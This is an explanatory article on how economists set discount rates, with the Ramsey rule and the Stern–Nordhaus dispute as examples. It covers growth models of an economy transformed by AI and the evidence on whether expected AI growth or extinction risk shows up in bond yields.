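# Discount Rates and Interest Rates in Economic Models of Transformative AI

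## The Ramsey rule and its growth term

A discount rate converts a future benefit into its value today. At 3% a year, $1 million due in 50 years is worth about $223,000 now, and at 5% it is worth about $82,000. Governments need such a rate whenever they pay now for something that helps people decades later, such as a flood barrier or a cut in carbon emissions. Economists give two reasons for discounting later benefits. The first, which some people hold, is that later wellbeing counts for less. The second is that if the economy grows, the people who receive the benefit will be richer than people now, so an extra dollar will do less for them.

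Because the discount rate depends on growth, it also depends on forecasts of technology, including AI. Transformative AI means AI able to do most or all human work, and so to change the economy's long-run growth rate or labour's share of income. Suppose a government can pay today for a benefit of fixed size that people will receive in 50 years. The recipients will be almost three times as rich as people today if consumption per person grows at 2% a year, and about 150 times as rich if AI raises growth to 10%. On ordinary assumptions, the benefit at 10% growth is worth roughly a fiftieth of its value at 2% growth.

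### Deriving the rule

That answer comes from the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. The formula does not appear in Ramsey's paper; later economists derived it from his model, as a Cato Institute analysis points out. *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2012), which collects the advice a panel of economists gave the US Environmental Protection Agency, includes a clear derivation.

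Picture a planner who wants to maximise the wellbeing of present and future people together. Average consumption is c₀ today and cₜ in t years. The planner can give up ε dollars today to provide one extra dollar in year t. The highest price worth paying is the ε at which the loss now equals the gain later:

u′(c₀) · ε = e^(−ρt) · u′(cₜ)

Here u′(c) is the wellbeing that one extra dollar brings to someone who already consumes c, and ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it is later. The standard utility function makes u′(c) equal to c^(−η). The number η, the curvature, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With η = 1, an extra dollar does half as much for a person who is twice as rich. With η = 2 it does a quarter as much. Solving for ε gives the discount factor, the value today of one dollar in year t:

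ε = e^(−ρt) · (cₜ/c₀)^(−η)

If consumption per person grows at an average rate g, then cₜ/c₀ = e^(gt), and the factor becomes e^(−(ρ + ηg)t). The discount rate is therefore

r = ρ + ηg

and ηg is its growth term.

The version with cₜ/c₀ is more useful for thinking about AI because it shows that only total growth over the period matters. If consumption grows at 2% a year for 40 years and at 10% a year for ten, it rises about sixfold whether the fast decade comes first or last. With ρ = 1% and η = 1, a dollar in year 50 is worth ten cents today in either case. Benefits that arrive before a late boom starts are discounted less than they would be if the boom had come first.

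The table gives the present value of $1 million due in 50 years, with ρ fixed at 1% and continuous compounding.

| Growth per year | Consumption per person in year 50 | Rate, η = 1 | Value today, η = 1 | Rate, η = 2 | Value today, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7 times today's | 3% | $223,000 | 5% | $82,000 |
| 10% | 148 times | 11% | $4,100 | 21% | $28 |
| 30% | 3.3 million times | 31% | 19 cents | 61% | far below a cent |

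*AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, uses the same jump from 3% to 31% to show how AI could affect interest rates. Its threshold for "explosive growth", 30% a year, comes from a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson.

Values of 1 and 2 for η are well within the range that economists have inferred from behaviour. Arrow and colleagues cite an average of 1.6 implied by British income tax schedules since the Second World War, and 0.7 implied by rich countries' spending on development aid. Studies of how people buy insurance give values between 2 and 4, according to *Discounting for climate change*, a survey by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The survey also suggests a way for readers to test their own view, which is to ask how much of the money taken from someone with £50,000 to help someone with £20,000 could be lost on the way before the transfer stopped being worthwhile.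 A person who would accept a loss of at most 60% has an η of 1.

All this evidence comes from comparisons between people whose incomes differ by modest multiples. The bottom row of the table applies the same η to people millions of times richer than anyone making those comparisons. Greaves remarks that economists assume a constant η only because it keeps the mathematics tractable. The assumption does little harm at 2% growth, but at 30% nearly the whole result depends on it. The rule also applies only to small changes to a given growth path, so economists can use it to value a flood barrier in a world with transformative AI, but not the arrival of the AI itself.

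### Four different rates

Arguments about discounting often go wrong because people use "the discount rate" for several quantities. Pure time preference applies to wellbeing. The social discount rate applies to consumption, and a government uses it to compare dollars at different dates. The Ramsey rule is one way to set this rate. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* uses it explicitly, deriving Britain's official rate as ρ + ηg. The real interest rate is the market return on safe lending after inflation. The return on capital is what one more unit of machines or other capital yields per year.

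The return on private capital and the yield on government bonds can differ widely. In 2003 the US Office of Management and Budget gave agencies a discount rate of 7%, its estimate of the average pretax return on private capital, and another of 3%, the average real yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous 30 years. That yield has since fallen closer to 2%.

Under ideal conditions, which Greaves sets out, the social discount rate, the interest rate and the return on capital are equal. Society must already be saving the right amount. If capital returned more than the social discount rate, ρ + ηg, people would gain by consuming less and investing more until the two were equal. Investors must also capture the whole social return on what they build. Then nobody would lend at 3% while a new machine yielded 5%, or buy a machine yielding 3% while lending paid 5%, so the interest rate and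 the return on capital would converge. Greaves calls the assumption about investors "wildly implausible", because so many investments help or harm third parties. Risk also separates the return on capital from the interest rate, since a machine can fail and a government bond almost never defaults. Pure time preference equals the other three rates only if all these conditions hold and consumption is also not growing.

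When the Ramsey rate differs from the return on capital, the right discount rate depends on how the money would otherwise be used. Suppose the Ramsey rule gives 3%, capital returns 7%, and a public project returns 5%. The project is better than consuming the money today, but worse than investing it in ordinary capital and leaving the proceeds to the same future people.

The Ramsey rule can also describe how a household chooses between spending and saving. In that case the condition, which economists call the Euler equation, holds when the household cannot gain by shifting consumption between dates. It predicts what markets will do if people expect growth, whereas the planner's version prescribes how a government should weigh the future. The two versions can give different discount rates, as they did in climate economics.

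### Stern and Nordhaus

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale, who built one of the first models to combine the economy with the climate, favoured a gradual start. The two disagreed little about the science, and Greaves traces their different recommendations almost entirely to the discount rate, which was 1.4% for Stern and about 5% for Nordhaus. Avoiding $1 million of damage a century from now is worth $247,000 today at Stern's rate and $6,700 at Nordhaus's.

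The growth term accounts for 2.7 points of the 3.6-point gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, although people often remember their quarrel as one about pure time preference. Stern multiplied 1.3% growth by an η of 1, and Nordhaus multiplied 2% growth by an η of 2. The other 0.9 points come from ρ, which Stern set at 0.1%, purely to allow for the chance of human extinction, and Nordhaus set at 1% in the version that Greaves tabulates.

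Nordhaus argued that the discount rate on goods is a fact about markets. Real returns clustered around 6%, and even a 4% return, combined with Stern's growth rate and η, would require a ρ of 2.7%. In his view, overriding savers' actual choices imposes a planner's ethics on the public. Stern's defenders answered that how a government *should* weigh future people is an ethical question that saving decisions cannot settle. People who discount their own old age have not expressed a view about strangers born next century. Market rates also carry little authority if society is saving the wrong amount, and the two sides disagreed partly about whether it was.

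The economist Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's near-zero ρ but calculated that combining it with Stern's η of 1 would require people to save 97.5% of output. Others replied that the calculation leaves out technological progress. Dasgupta proposed an η of 2 to 3 instead, which would have raised Stern's discount rate through the growth term without giving up the commitment to impartiality.

US climate policy still shows how much the choice of discount rate matters. The Cato Institute analysis reran GIVE, a climate model used for recent federal estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. The damage was $183 a ton with the settings that correspond to a near-term discount rate of 2%, and $78 with those for 3%. Official figures went from $42 under Obama to $7 or less under Trump and $190 under Biden, largely because the rate changed. In 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop considering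 the number.

Faster growth would make disagreement about η matter far more than disagreement about ρ. Raising η from 1 to 2 adds two percentage points to the discount rate when growth is 2%, ten when it is 10%, and thirty when it is 30%, while the disputed part of ρ stays at about one point. In a rapidly growing economy, someone using Stern's ρ and someone using Nordhaus's would reach nearly the same discount rate if they agreed about η.

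### When growth is uncertain

So far g has been a known number. Arrow and colleagues give the usual correction for the case where growth varies randomly from year to year around a mean μ, with standard deviation σ:

r = ρ + ημ − ½η²σ²

Economists call the last piece the precautionary term. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate because the high value of an extra dollar in futures where people are poor outweighs its lower value in futures where they are rich. The effect is usually small. With ρ = 0, η = 2 and US data from 1889 to 1978 (mean growth of 1.8%, standard deviation of 3.6%), the rate falls from 3.6% to 3.34%.

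The correction is small because good and bad years largely cancel out. Uncertainty about AI is different because it concerns whether growth will move to a much higher path and stay there. The classic treatment of such lasting uncertainty is Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He argues for averaging the discount factors across scenarios rather than the discount rates.

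Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of 10% growth and a 70% chance of 2% growth, with ρ = 1%, η = 1 and a 50-year horizon. A dollar in year 50 is worth $0.223 today in the slow scenario and $0.004 in the fast one. The average is 0.7 × 0.223 + 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.157, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 3.7%. Putting the average growth rate, 4.4%, into the Ramsey rule instead gives a rate of 5.4% and a discount factor of 0.067, less than half the correct value. If the growth rate varied independently each year with the same odds, 5.4% would be nearly right, because the precautionary term would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

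The effective rate also falls with the horizon. In the same example, it is 4.8% for a benefit ten years away and 3.2% for one 200 years away, and it approaches 3%, the rate in the slow scenario. Compounding shrinks the fast scenario's contribution to almost nothing, so the rate for the distant future approaches the lowest one considered possible. More modest uncertainty has the same effect over a longer period. Arrow and colleagues show that with η = 2 and an even chance of 1% or 3% growth, the rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years.

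In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier exposed a gap in Weitzman's argument. One can equally well carry the project's cost forward and average its value at the end of the period. In the example, that gives an effective rate of 8.7%, and the rate rises with the horizon. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) settled the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain*. They explain that both methods ignore how much a dollar is worth to the people who have it in each scenario. Once they weight each scenario by that value, the methods agree, and the rate declines with the horizon, as Weitzman had said.

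Plain averaging is exactly right with η = 1, because the weights drop out. It is also right with η = 2 if today's consumption is the same in both scenarios. If people spend more as soon as they learn they are on the fast path, that path gets less weight, and the effective rate is lower again.

Disagreements about values should not be averaged. Weitzman later surveyed more than 2,000 economists and treated the spread of their preferred rates as uncertainty about the true one. The panel of Arrow and colleagues unanimously rejected this approach where the spread reflects different values. It makes sense to assign probabilities to growth of 2% or 10% because we will eventually observe the growth rate, but no observation will settle how much weight the rich deserve against the poor, so results for η = 1 and η = 2 should be reported separately.

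When discount factors are averaged across scenarios, a probability p of explosive growth can reduce the value of a fixed future sum by at most the fraction p, because the slow scenario alone still contributes 1 − p of the original value. In the example, a 30% chance of fast growth removes 29% of the value, and raising growth in the fast scenario from 10% to 30% removes only about half a percentage point more. The value of a fixed distant sum can fall by a factor of ten only if the probability of fast growth is at least 90%. This limit applies only if the sum is the same in both scenarios, so it does not cover benefits that grow with income.

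## Interest and growth in models of an automated economy

Economists usually use the Ramsey rule to calculate a discount rate from a growth rate. In the simplest model of a fully automated economy, technology instead fixes the return on capital, the interest rate has to match that return, and growth then depends on how people respond to the interest rate.

The model appears in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023) that was revised in September 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. The survey covers growth and wages. It includes interest rates mainly because they affect how much people save, so most of what follows about discount rates is an inference from the models.

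### When machines replace labour

Today machines and workers need each other. A second truck is of little use without a second driver, so a country that only accumulates machines runs into diminishing returns. Suppose AI removes that limit completely and machines can do everything workers do. Output is then

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the fixed number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. If a machine costs one unit of output, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The millionth machine adds as much as the first, so the economy can keep growing through investment alone, while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

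Nobody would lend at less than A when they could buy a machine instead, and nobody would borrow at more. The interest rate therefore equals A, minus the cost of wear and tear. The Euler equation, r = ρ + ηg, still describes savers, but now r is known and g is not:

g = (r − ρ)/η

With a net return of 20% and ρ = 1%, consumption per person grows at 19% a year if η = 1 and at 9.5% if η = 2. People with a higher η are less willing to give up consumption now for a much richer future, so they save less and the economy grows more slowly.

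When growth is taken as given, a higher η raises the discount rate. In this model the rate is 20% whether η is 1 or 2, so a fixed $1 million due in 50 years is worth about $45 today. The government's discount rate matches this only if it uses the same η as savers. If savers have an η of 2 and the government uses 1, the government's Ramsey rate is 10.5%, far below the 20% it could earn by buying machines.

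The 19% figure also requires people to save 95% of their net income once nearly all income comes from machines yielding 20%. With η = 2, they save 47.5%. Dasgupta's objection to Stern rested on the same formula, but the reply about technological progress does not help here because A is constant. If people saved a quarter of their net income, growth would be 5% while capital returned 20%. At that growth rate, the Ramsey rule would give a discount rate of 6% or 11%, depending on η, so society would be saving much too little by that standard.

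*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to gauge how large A could be. It estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with no other technological improvement, if it concentrated production in the sectors that matter most for building more capital. This maximum growth rate corresponds to a return of about 69% a year. With η = 2 and ρ = 1%, growth would be 34%.

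### Why lower saving does not stop the acceleration

The model so far holds A constant. But once labour is no longer scarce, the most profitable inventions are those that make machines more productive, so A is likely to rise, which makes growth speed up over time. People who expect to be vastly richer have little reason to save, but Trammell and Korinek use the Euler equation to show why this is not enough to stop the process.

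Let Rₜ be what a dollar saved today becomes by year t. Over t years the Euler equation becomes

c₀^(−η) = e^(−ρt) · Rₜ · cₜ^(−η)

Solving for consumption growth gives

cₜ/c₀ = e^(−ρt/η) · Rₜ^(1/η)

If A starts at A₀ and grows at a constant rate a, compounding the rising interest rate gives

Rₜ = exp[(A₀/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

This is double-exponential growth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Consumption grows with the η-th root of Rₜ, where η measures households' reluctance to postpone consumption. This is the square root when η = 2 and the tenth root when η = 10, but any fixed root of a double exponential is still a double exponential.

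The table shows what happens if A starts at 10% and grows by 5% a year (from 10% to about 10.5% in the first year), with ρ = 1% and η = 2.

| Year | Interest rate | Growth of consumption | What $1 saved in year 0 has become | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.5% | $1 | today's level |
| 20 | 27% | 13% | $31 | 5 times |
| 40 | 74% | 36% | $354,000 | 490 times |

Consumption growth passes 30% a year in year 36. If A had stayed at 10%, consumption would have risen only sixfold in 40 years. Raising η to 10 delays the rise in growth above 30% until year 68.

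η would have to rise roughly in step with A to keep growth at its initial 4.5%. By year 40 it would be about 16, which means that doubling a person's consumption would make an extra dollar worth about 65,000 times less to them. Estimates of η from people's behaviour go no higher than about 4. Trammell and Korinek conclude that the acceleration fails only if η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. Even if growth stayed at 4.5%, the interest rate in year 40 would be 74%, so in this model satiated savers would slow growth without bringing down the discount rate.

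The argument treats all savers as one household, but a real economy has several kinds of savers. Trammell and Korinek cite models in which retirees with high discount rates own most of the capital, which would hold back investment. However, they also cite evidence that people who live off capital save more than people who live off wages, and automation shifts income from wages to capital.

### Land and other fixed inputs

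Machines also need land, minerals and energy. Trammell and Korinek show that if these account for a fixed share s of income, growth no longer accelerates but settles at a steady rate equal to productivity growth divided by s. Before automation, the divisor is about two thirds, the combined income share of labour and everything else that does not accumulate with output.

Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. With productivity growth of 1% a year, an economy in which capital earns a third of income grows at 1.5% a year. If natural resources were the only input limiting growth and earned 5% of income, the economy would grow at 20% a year. Growth would be 10% if the resource share were 10%, and 5% if it were 20%.

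In the long run, growth again determines the interest rate, as in the usual reading of the Ramsey rule. Productivity and the resource share set growth, and the return on capital adjusts until people save enough to support it. At 20% growth and ρ = 1%, the interest rate is 21% with η = 1 and 41% with η = 2. But when the resource share is so small, diminishing returns set in very slowly, and the economy could behave for decades as if A alone determined the interest rate.

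If nothing can substitute for some resource, its share of income eventually rises towards 100%, and output can grow only as fast as people learn to use the resource more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek do not expect this limit to bind soon. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it.

### Automating research alone

If AI automates research but people still have to produce goods, the long-run effect may be small because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate under which each further gain in productivity needs so much more research that automated research cannot sustain exponential growth with a constant population. If the population grows at 1% a year, automating research raises long-run growth per person from 0.33% to 0.5%, which adds a sixth of a percentage point to the growth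 term at η = 1.

A burst of growth could still occur on the way. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. In some fields, the difficulty of finding new ideas has also risen more slowly than in others. In semiconductors and AI software, past returns to research have been high enough that automated research could sustain explosive growth if those fields needed no other inputs. It is unsettled whether they need other inputs, such as data from the wider economy.

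### Davidson's feedback loop

The largest effects come from automating both production and research. This case underlies Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the source of the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

In Davidson's account, for most of history more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. This loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth at the technological frontier settled at a steady rate. AI could restore this loop because an economy can turn extra output directly into more AI workers and researchers. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

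Trammell and Korinek give a condition under which such a loop accelerates without population growth:

ξ > β(1 − α)

Here α measures how strongly output responds to more capital, ξ measures how strongly research does, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Automating production raises α, which makes research feedback far easier to sustain. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery, the pessimistic estimate of research productivity fits β = 3. With α at a third, roughly its value today, sustaining the feedback would then require ξ above 2, which is out of reach if ξ is only 1 even when research is fully automated. If automation raises α to 0.95, a ξ of just over 0.15 is enough.

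The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The limits to explosive growth*, objects that the explosive result is "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". If doubling machines and AI workers slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates without limit. Davidson answers that returns to these inputs will be increasing, because a larger economy also produces more ideas. The objection matters less for discounting, because steady growth can also be very fast. The economy with a 5% resource share is just on the steady-growth side of the knife edge, and it still grows at 20% a year as long as productivity keeps improving by 1% a year.

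Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, considered Davidson's question and examined nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims. They found none decisive and judged it plausible that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour would raise growth about tenfold.

Davidson was forecasting output and did not try to value future benefits. The discount rates of 31% and 61% come from applying the Ramsey rule to his threshold and assuming that consumption per person grows as fast as output. Consumption could lag behind output for years if people put most of the new output into building machines.

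### Bottlenecks

Economists' main objection is that some tasks will resist automation and hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. Studying past US growth sector by sector, they find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at individual tasks. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving humans to quickly improving machines, but output still depends on the tasks that aren't automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti calculate output will be only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, that 4% adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to the growth term when η = 1.

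A simple example shows how strong the constraint is. Suppose labour is the only scarce input and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another. If machines could do half of all tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, and workers moved to the other half, total output would rise only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold if machines took over 90% of tasks.

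These bottlenecks cap the level of output, but growth can be very fast while the economy approaches the cap. For example, a fourfold rise in output over 20 years adds seven percentage points to annual growth. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads. In simulations from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated just 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70% of tasks.

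Bottlenecks in consumer goods would matter most for discounting. For example, robots might build robots without human help while people still wanted human nurses and waiters. Trammell and Korinek describe a borderline case in which consumption grows at only a fraction of the rate of the machine stock. If that fraction is a third and the number of machines grows by 18% a year, consumption grows by 6%, which is the rate to use in the growth term. The interest rate on consumer goods would also be lower than the rate at which machines reproduce, because machines would keep losing value relative to those goods.

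### Growth forecasts in 2026

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest range of recent figures from a single model. This September working paper from The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, uses the same elasticity of 0.5 and assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. Annual GDP growth reaches 2.4% by 2030 in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2% without AI.

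Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios comes from how much work AI does and how well it does it. AI performed an estimated 1.4% of the US economy's work in mid-2026. By 2030 this share is 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one, where AI also more than doubles productivity on the work it is used for. Faster research contributes little by then, and the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

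In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth of 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely, though they stress that they are not making a forecast. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that this can lead to explosive growth in a textbook model, but they doubt whether all the necessary conditions will hold at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce rather than on human services or scarce physical goods. Firms would need buyers and a reason to invest, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay limited, and automated research would have to produce very rapid technological progress.

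People have long worried that automation will leave too few buyers for what it produces. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass production must decline once people lose the jobs that pay for its products. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the income workers lose goes to the owners of machines, who can spend or invest it. Demand then fails only if the owners want no more consumption, now or later, which is close to the case where η rises without limit.

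The table converts these figures into growth terms. For the scenarios, it approximates growth per person by subtracting the model's labour-force growth of 0.33% a year, and it treats consumption as growing at the same rate as output.

| Estimate | Growth per person, equal to the growth term at η = 1 | Growth term at η = 2 | Net return on capital in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2030 | 2.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% |
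| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2030 | 5.1% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2030 | 15.1% | 30.1% | 8.3% |
| Moll and Imas, next 10–15 years | 4–5% | 8–10% | none given |

In the extreme scenario, the return on capital is far below what the Ramsey rule would require. With ρ = 1%, households expecting their consumption to grow by 15% a year would want a return of 16% or 31% before saving more, but the return in the model is only 8.3%. Korinek and colleagues note in a footnote that their model has no Euler equation linking the return on capital to growth, and that adding one could raise the return substantially. They instead assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%, partly because world markets finance computing hardware and firms can build it within a year or two.

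That assumption affects growth as well as interest. If capital responds only a third as strongly, 2030 GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above its path without AI instead of 32%, and the return is 10.3%. If investors supply any amount of capital at the old return of 6.5%, GDP is 43% above that path. A model in which savers demanded more for waiting would probably have a higher interest rate and slower growth than the published scenario.

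The present value of a distant benefit also depends on total growth until it arrives, so a single year's growth rate is a poor guide to it. If consumption in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, the present value of a fixed benefit in that year is 24% lower with η = 1 and 43% lower with η = 2. Moll and Imas likewise prefer to think in levels rather than growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year makes people twice as rich in 15 years, and growth of 16.6% makes them ten times as rich.

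In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, so MacAskill's side is betting that the true probability is higher and Moll's side that it is lower. A single year of such growth would settle the bet, but with η = 1 it would reduce the value of later fixed benefits by only about 11% compared with a year of ordinary 2% growth.

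## Whether expected AI growth raises interest rates before it arrives

A 30-year government bond repays its holder in 30 years. If investors expect AI to have made everyone much richer by then, they should want the bond less today, so its price should fall and its yield rise long before the technology exists. In January 2023 Chow and colleagues used this reasoning to test whether markets expect transformative AI. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March.

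### From expected growth to bond yields

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the argument. Its first premise is that people prefer to spread their consumption over time. An extra dollar later is worth little to someone who expects to be far richer and nothing to someone who expects to be dead, so both will save less or borrow more. The real interest rate then has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. The last premise is that bond traders foresee these outcomes in time, even if ordinary households do not.

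In the Ramsey rule, expected growth raises the interest rate through the growth term. Extinction risk raises it through ρ, the rate of pure time preference, so a 1% annual risk of extinction adds about one percentage point.

Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to AI companies' shares as a gauge of expected AI growth because many other things affect share prices. Extinction would make the shares worthless, a government might seize the profits, and the winning company might not be publicly traded. Faster growth can also lower share prices if it raises the discount rate on future profits enough to outweigh the rise in profits.

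Only yields on bonds that mature after the boom begins should rise, and a modest probability of a boom raises even those only slightly. Suppose growth is 2% for the next ten years and AI may then raise it to 30%. The table shows the resulting real yields with ρ = 1% and η = 1, if people do not change their consumption in the meantime.

| Chance of a boom starting in year 10 | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
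|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 21.7% |

The yields rise slowly because most of the bond's value comes from the slow scenario. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not think a boom is nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence against a 10% chance of one, because that would add only a third of a percentage point to the 30-year yield, an increase that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary market movements.

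### Growth forecasts and real rates in 89 countries

Chow and colleagues checked whether real interest rates have followed growth expectations in the past. They used ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, which the firm Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters. For 14 countries they took real rates directly from inflation-linked bonds, and for the wider sample they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They also removed an estimate of government default risk from both measures.

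When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, the real rate on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher. In the wider sample, where the real rate is harder to measure, the difference was 0.2 points. Chow and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, which give between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. If nothing else moved growth forecasts and interest rates together, this average would be an estimate of η. At η = 0.53, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to the interest rate, compared with 28 points at η = 1.

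Applying this result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. Chow and colleagues left out cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although the relationship stays positive when those cases are included. Changes in expected growth also account for at most a tenth of the variation in real rate changes. The evidence is correlational because the 2023 draft does not complete a planned causal test based on patent announcements.

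*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) notes that other economists have found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Those studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of expected inflation, or both. Short-term rates are a poor test because central banks raise them to slow the economy, so high rates coincide with low growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a June 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues still finds a positive relationship for medium-term rates.

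The evidence on extinction is more indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but Chow and colleagues accept that lower saving by some individuals does not necessarily raise interest rates for a whole economy. There is little evidence on threats to everyone at once beyond a suggestive comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, in which national saving was lower where more people feared nuclear war.

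### New goods

The assumption that people need an extra dollar less as they get richer is open to question. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can give people more of what they already buy, or things that no one could buy before. A millionaire in 1900 could not buy antibiotics at any price. If AI leads to comparable inventions, people in 2050 may be much richer and still have very good uses for another dollar.

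Philip Trammell has worked this out formally. In the case Chow and colleagues describe, new goods keep the value of an extra dollar high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. The growth term then disappears, and the interest rate stays at ρ however fast measured growth becomes. In less extreme cases, part of the growth term remains. If measured consumption grows by 10% a year and new goods offset half of the resulting fall in the value of an extra dollar, the growth term at η = 1 is five percentage points instead of ten.

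If new goods have this effect, low yields do not show whether a boom is coming, though yields would still reflect any fear of extinction. Low yields would also be the right guide for a government, because the new goods that keep the interest rate low would make a dollar more valuable to future people.

A similar result holds if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. A boom that enriches everybody equally would then leave an extra dollar as valuable as before. Few economists think people care only about relative consumption, and if people also care somewhat about their own absolute consumption, a boom still raises the interest rate.

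### Who prices safe bonds

The models discussed so far assume that everyone shares in the growth. The economist Caleb Maresca drops that assumption in two models, which give opposite results for interest rates.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an AI that takes over all human work on the day it arrives, with the wages going to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns that day. In the baseline case, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more of the AI labour. After AI arrives, growth rises to 30%, Davidson's threshold. Maresca takes the arrival dates from two sets of forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus.

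| Source of arrival dates | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

In the columns without a race, expected growth raises the 30-year rate and hardly changes the one-year rate, consistent with the argument of Chow and colleagues. The race raises both rates because each dollar of capital now earns a claim on future AI labour in addition to its usual return. Bonds carry no such claim, so they have to pay more than capital earns in production. Otherwise, every household would borrow without limit to buy capital.

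Households in this model save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls "admittedly extreme". This saving lowers the productive return on capital while the interest rate stays high. Because the households are identical, they end up with equal shares of the AI labour and gain nothing from the consumption they gave up.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract describing Maresca's second model. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors get for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Before AI arrives, expectations of it slightly lower yields at every maturity, even when Maresca assumes very fast adoption.

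The sign reverses because the models differ in whether the people who price safe bonds gain much from AI. In the 2025 model, every household owns capital and can buy more, so bonds have to compete with investments that gain from AI growth. In the 2026 model, as Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets. The people who price safe bonds get little of that wealth, and their wages may lose value, so they will accept a low return to save for a poorer future.

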